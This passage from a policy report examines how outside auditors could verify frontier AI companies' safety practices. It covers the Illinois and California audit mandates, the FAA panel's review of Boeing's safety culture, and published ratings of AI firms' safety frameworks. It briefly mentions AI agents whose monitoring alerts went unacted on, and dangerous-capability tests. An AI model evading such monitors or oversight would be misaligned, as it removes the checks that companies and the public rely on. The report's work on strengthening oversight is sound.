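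Kalkar and colleagues would combine the last three approaches. Companies would have to pay into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would assign each job. Evaluators would compete by submitting plans that state what they would test and what evidence they would need. A company could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of skill, but couldn't pick a replacement. The evaluator would earn its fee by completing agreed stages of the work, and could report that the company had supplied too little evidence to support a conclusion.

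That last point would help even without a fund, because it would stop a company from passing by withholding records. The rest of the scheme requires several new institutions and would take years to build. Once California has designated some IVOs, Illinois could get part of the benefit sooner by letting an Illinois agency choose each developer's auditor from among them. Developers would still pay, but an auditor who wrote a harsh report would no longer depend on the developer for the next contract.

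### Are the mandates ahead of the field?

When the Illinois bill was in committee, state senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators then clarified who could serve as an auditor, but that TechNet, a technology industry group, still feared "highly subjective determinations" by private auditors.

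Kalkar and colleagues develop this objection further. They support independent verification but think "momentum is outpacing design". Nobody has set the criteria for certifying AI evaluators or built the institutions to apply them. Many questions have no validated method, so even a competent evaluator may use a test that doesn't measure what it should. The pool of evaluators is also small and has close ties to the developers' staff.

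Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which mostly come from accounting. These standards can help an auditor gather evidence and document a conclusion, but not decide whether a model is safe. Shea Brown, head of the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that there are no settled standards for what counts as sufficient testing of AI, and that clients struggle to tell which evaluators are competent.

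Didech, a state representative who supported the Illinois bill, disagreed that the field was unready. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes him pointing to a growing number of small specialist firms and to large accounting firms that could already do the audits. Fathom observes that accountants understand independence and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how AI fails. The Illinois rule on qualifications may bring the two groups together, because an accounting firm can meet it by hiring the specialists.

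Passing a mandate before the field is ready could also help it develop, because few firms will train auditors or pay for accreditation if no one has to hire them, and standards are hard to write without experience of real audits. Brown expects legal pressure to create demand for evaluators soon and wants them to be ready. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and also funds AVERI, wants the field to build its standards before a disaster forces it to.

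In financial auditing, the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 created a lasting demand for audited accounts, and a large profession grew to meet it. But that demand did not ensure that auditors were independent, and Congress did not create a national board to inspect them until 2002, after Enron had collapsed.

The objection about readiness applies more strongly to the federal proposals than to the Illinois act. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, evaluators would have to verify that developers were reducing catastrophic risks, which may require tests that nobody has validated. Much of the Illinois audit covers simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and gave a senior employee real authority over safety. A competent auditor can answer many of these now. Illinois also left almost 18 months between signing the act and the first audits. But California's criteria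 are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, and its registry could open as much as a year later, so the first Illinois auditors may get little help from either.

Kalkar and colleagues also object to the laws' focus on catastrophe. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most harm from AI falls far below that. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an outside evaluation. A test of the model by itself wouldn't show whether the screening was fair. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine AI systems where people use them, and to serve the schools, employers and other organisations that buy them.

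Two of the paper's four authors have an interest in this because they work at Humane Intelligence, which sells evaluations of this kind. The paper's description is accurate for Illinois and both federal proposals, but SB 813 covers AI systems of any kind and doesn't limit the risks to catastrophes, and Connecticut's pilot assesses systems in use. A narrow law can also be a sensible place to begin, because a customer can often check a hiring tool's decisions for bias, whereas only the developer can let someone examine an unreleased model. Whether California's IVOs take on everyday harms will depend largely on who is willing to pay them for it.

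## Assessing a company's risk culture

An Illinois auditor will be able to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but may never learn whether its engineers felt free to report a bad result. Whether they feel free to do so depends on the company's risk culture, which is usually called safety culture in aviation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for assessing risk culture or internal processes at AI companies.

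Since then, outsiders have made more progress in assessing companies' internal processes than their culture. METR examined how four companies supervise their own AI agents, and Illinois will require yearly audits that cover developers' internal controls, but culture is at most a side issue in both. Researchers have also tended to postpone the subject. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers risk management stage by stage but leaves out what others call risk governance, to keep the scope manageable.

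A company's risk culture is what people do when the policy is vague or the person in charge is in a hurry. Written policies, governance structures and technical safeguards are easier to inspect, so they are easily mistaken for culture. A policy describes what employees should do, a governance structure sets out who may decide, and a technical safeguard blocks certain actions whatever anyone decides. A company can therefore have an excellent policy and a poor culture, and a small company with hardly any written policy may have a good one.

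### A bad result two days before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday an engineer finds that the model completed a simulated attack on a power company in 3 of 40 runs. No earlier version had completed the attack. The table lists questions outside assessors might later ask about this release.

| Type of assessment | Main question | Evidence | What it could miss |
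|---|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | Can the model really do this, and do the safeguards stop it? | More runs, transcripts, tests with the filters on | Whether anyone acted on the result |
| Process audit | Did the company follow its release procedure? | The procedure, test logs, messages and sign-offs | Results that nobody recorded |
| Culture assessment | Would an engineer here report such a result, and would managers want to hear it? | Confidential interviews, surveys, what happened to people who objected before | Whether the model is dangerous |

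The engineer might decide that the three successes were a glitch, rerun the test with a smaller budget, get no successes, and record only the second result. A good technical evaluator could still discover what the model can do, but a process auditor would probably find a passed test and a signature from the right manager. To understand what went wrong, someone would have to ask the engineer why they reran the test. The engineer may have made an honest mistake, or may have remembered a colleague who missed a promotion after delaying the previous launch.

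A culture assessment helps outsiders judge how far they can rely on the records that the other assessors use. A good culture doesn't make a model safe, because honest and careful people can still run a bad test, so a culture assessment can't replace the other two assessments.

### The panel that examined Boeing

Aviation offers a detailed example of such an assessment. Koenig (2024) reports that a 2020 law, which reformed how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft after the two 737 MAX crashes, also required a study of Boeing. An expert panel began work in March 2023 and published its findings on 26 February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

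Congress wanted to know whether Boeing's procedures fostered a safety culture and whether its efforts to put safety above all other priorities had worked. It also asked whether Boeing could make sound decisions in the work that its regulator, the FAA, delegates to it. More than 1,000 people at Boeing do this work, which includes approving designs and inspecting aircraft. Boeing pays them, so they have a conflict of interest much like that of an evaluator who depends on a developer.

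The law specified the panel's membership in detail. The 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions, universities and other manufacturers, and included officials of the two unions that represent Boeing's machinists and engineers. Many had some stake in Boeing, so Congress was mostly balancing interests rather than excluding them. Congress was stricter about the panel's one lawyer, who could not have worked for Boeing in the previous ten years. AEF-1 has no such look-back period.

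The panel drew on three kinds of evidence:

- **Documents.** Boeing supplied more than 4,000 pages, including over 100 policies and procedures.
- **Surveys.** The panel analysed seven surveys that Boeing and the two unions had run, but did not run its own.
- **Interviews.** Over 11 weeks, panel members held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each. They spoke to Boeing employees at every level, from the assembly line to the board of directors, and to FAA staff.

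The panel organised the evidence using a model by the psychologist James Reason, which divides safety culture into five parts. In a reporting culture, people report errors and near misses. A just culture treats honest mistakes fairly but does not excuse recklessness. A flexible culture lets the people with the most relevant expertise lead in a crisis. A learning culture changes its practices after something goes wrong. In an informed culture, managers know where the dangers are.

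The panel found that Boeing's safety management procedures reflected the international and American frameworks. But many employees didn't know what the procedures were for, and people at all levels were unaware of the company's safety metrics. In its documents, Boeing described an informed culture mainly as one where employees completed their training. It counted how many had done so but did not measure what they had learned.

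Boeing set up a confidential reporting portal, Speak Up, in 2019. Employees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. The panel couldn't verify that anyone recorded and resolved the concerns they raised that way. Some managers who set pay and promotions could also be asked to investigate reports from within their own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report anything.

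In 2021, Boeing moved administration of the delegated work away from its design engineers to make the people doing that work more independent. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, though managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough decisions. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. An auditor who looked only at the new organisation chart would have thought the problem was largely solved.

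### What came of it, and how good the evidence was

The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It wanted Boeing to record the concerns that employees raise informally, tell people what happened to their reports, and create an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust. It also recommended regular culture assessments with help from outside professionals.

The panel gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the head of the FAA cut this to 90 days, according to a hearing statement from Senator Cantwell's office. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing alone and seven for the FAA itself. It was tracking the completion of each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). No regulator would follow up METR's or Apollo's recommendations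 to an American AI company in this way.

The evidence had weaknesses. The panel usually reported what "many" or "some" interviewees said, without giving numbers, so readers can't tell how common the fear of retaliation was. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report and stopped panel members from using assistants. The panel also gave weight to how few questions Boeing's people asked it, which it saw as a sign that the company did not seek advice or listen. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which could also explain why they asked so few.

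Even so, the main finding is convincing because different kinds of evidence support it. Boeing's manuals were sound, but interviews and union surveys both showed that many employees didn't know about the safety programme. Neither the manuals nor the interviews alone could have shown this gap.

Bank supervisors in the Netherlands also watch people make decisions. The Dutch central bank employs psychologists who interview executives, survey staff, and sit in on board meetings to see, for instance, whether anyone challenges the chief executive. Directors may behave better when observed, but a habit of open disagreement is hard to fake for a whole meeting. An evaluator inside an AI company could similarly attend the meetings where managers decide whether to release a model.

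### Scores for published safety frameworks

Nobody has published anything like the Boeing report for the companies whose evaluations are described here. The closest equivalents are ratings that outsiders produce, mostly from public documents.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the frameworks in which twelve companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, all working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave reasons, quotations from the framework, and suggestions for improvement.

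Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score of an imaginary company that had adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerable level of risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
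| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and monitoring whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the company discloses | 20% | 75% |

Governance had the widest gap between the median score and the ceiling. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

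The ratings include risk culture under governance, but they can cover only what companies write about it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could copy the best passages from its competitors' frameworks and score 54% overall, three times the median, without changing how its employees work. Boeing would presumably have rated well too, since its procedures followed the accepted frameworks.

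The ratings are still useful for assessing culture. A specific promise gives an interviewer something to ask about, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But many of the companies write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. When a framework is this vague, the outcome depends more on the people making the decisions, so a low score is a reason to examine the company's culture more closely.

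### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to assessing culture directly. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. One indicator, "reporting culture and whistleblowing track record", covers whether employees feel they can safely report concerns. The experts judge this from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third-party evidence.

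That indicator is one of four under governance and accountability, where Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and the other four companies failed. OpenAI's grade does not reflect its Hugging Face incident or its dismissal of three safety researchers, because the evidence was too early to include them.

The index gives one good example of a company's culture differing from its policy. The institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but wrote that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A rating based on the policy alone would have missed this. But the evidence became known because of a public dispute, so a company whose employees are too frightened to complain in public might look better than Meta.

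Culture also has little effect on a company's overall grade. The overall score is the average of six domains, and the experts choose their own weights within each domain. If they weighted the four governance indicators equally, a company that went from an F to an A on reporting culture would gain one grade point for governance but only 0.17 points overall, which is less than the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

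Two other indicators have more to do with a company's relations with the institute. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and answering is some evidence of openness. The other records whether the company endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but declining to sign it is little evidence of whether an engineer can stop a launch.

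The survey includes 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, but it goes to the company rather than to a sample of its employees. Five of the nine companies replied in 2026. Replies aren't always informative. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) chose "yes" when asked whether it had commissioned independent tests of its model before release, but then explained that it intended to share the model with evaluators it preferred not to name.

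The institute says that it can't verify companies' claims and may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. It also takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, so if the two organisations agree that a framework is weak, that is partly because they looked at the same things. Brundage and colleagues note that the index's experts may draw on private knowledge of the companies. This could make the grades more accurate, but readers can't tell when it happens.

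### Getting honest answers

Risk culture is hard to assess because the people who know most about it often have reasons to be careful about what they say. An employee may own shares in the company or hope for a promotion, and the dismissals at OpenAI have probably made some researchers more cautious. The company may also control access to its staff, as OpenAI does in its pilot with Apollo.

A simple calculation shows how much candour matters. Suppose assessors pick employees at random. If a share q of the staff have kept a serious concern to themselves, and each of these people would tell an assessor with probability r, the chance of hearing at least one such concern in n interviews is about

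P = 1 − (1 − q × r)ⁿ

Suppose 10% of employees have kept a concern to themselves and only one in four of them would tell an assessor. Fifteen interviews, about as many as METR held for its acceleration study at Anthropic, would give a 32% chance of hearing at least one concern. With 250 interviews, as at Boeing, hearing one would be close to certain. If assessors could earn enough trust that three in four would talk, 15 interviews would give a 69% chance, about the same as tripling the number of interviews without that added trust.

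Assessors can earn interviewees' trust by choosing whom to interview themselves, including people who have recently left, and by holding interviews away from the office. The company can help by promising in writing not to ask who said what, and by releasing former employees from any agreement that stops them from talking. If its lawyers insist on briefing people first, the assessors can ask for a copy of the briefing and publish it.

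Boeing's unions gave the panel a source that management did not control. Few AI researchers belong to a union that could run such a survey, so an outside body would have to do it. Even an anonymous survey can expose people in a small team. If only six people test a model for biological risks, a manager may work out who complained about those tests. Assessors can reduce this danger by reporting results only for larger groups, but the average may then hide a problem in one small safety team.

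The time required is a smaller obstacle. At an hour each, 250 interviews would take one person a little over six weeks of full-time work, not counting preparation and analysis. The skills may be harder to find, since technical evaluators' staff are mostly better at testing models than at interviewing nervous people. Boeing's panel included a NASA psychologist who worked on the agency's safety culture programme. Evaluators could hire such people or work with a firm that already assesses culture in other industries.

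### Do culture scores predict accidents?

A culture score is most useful if companies with low scores go on to have more accidents. Boeing's history gives some evidence that they do. Two years before the first 737 MAX crash, many of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator said in an internal survey that they felt undue pressure. But one case can't show how often such surveys give false alarms, and companies with similar results but no accident seldom become known.

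AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024) reports that the panel's review was already under way when a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. The panel published its conclusions seven weeks after the accident, so its report was not a prediction either. The panel had no mandate to investigate particular accidents, but wrote that the quality problems that became public during its work had amplified its concerns.

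There is far too little data to test whether culture scores predict accidents at AI companies. With only nine companies, as in the AI Safety Index, the correlation between the two would have to be about 0.67 or stronger to be distinguishable from chance. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since an accident can lower morale and therefore the culture score. As with METR's count of incidents, a company whose employees report everything could look more dangerous than one whose employees keep quiet.

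Assessors have no agreed scale either. Stelling and colleagues use percentages and the Future of Life Institute uses letters, while the Boeing panel gave no overall score. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C for governance means that everyone chose a C or that half chose an A and half an F. The institute could easily publish the range of grades without revealing who gave which.

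Assessors could study smaller, more frequent events instead of waiting for accidents. This is easier at AI companies than at Boeing, because software records much of what their agents do. An assessor could take 100 alerts from a company's monitoring system and check how many staff investigated, how long this took, and whether anyone stopped a run as a result. The assessor could then interview staff about the alerts that led to no action. Their answers would be especially valuable for cases like OpenAI's alert of June 2026, after which staff let the agents continue.

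Assessors can also check what happens to people who raise concerns. Suppose 80% of employees say in a survey that they feel safe objecting to a launch. Assessors could trace the last 20 objections and compare the objectors' pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues. Twenty cases are too few for firm statistics, but if most of the objectors had left within a year, the survey result would be hard to believe. A year of rushed launches with no objections would also be a reason to doubt it.

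Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after serious incidents. Repeating a survey with the same questions partly makes up for the lack of a common scale, because it compares the company with its own past. If 400 employees answer each time and the share who fear consequences for speaking up falls from 30% to 20%, the margin of error on the change is about 6 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. With 40 employees, the margin is about 19 points, so the same fall could easily be due to chance.

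Repeating the survey also gives managers time to learn which answers look good, particularly if their bonuses depend on the score. Assessors can keep the main questions fixed, change some of the others, and check the results against records each time. They should also find out who left between surveys, since fear can fall just because the most worried employees have gone.
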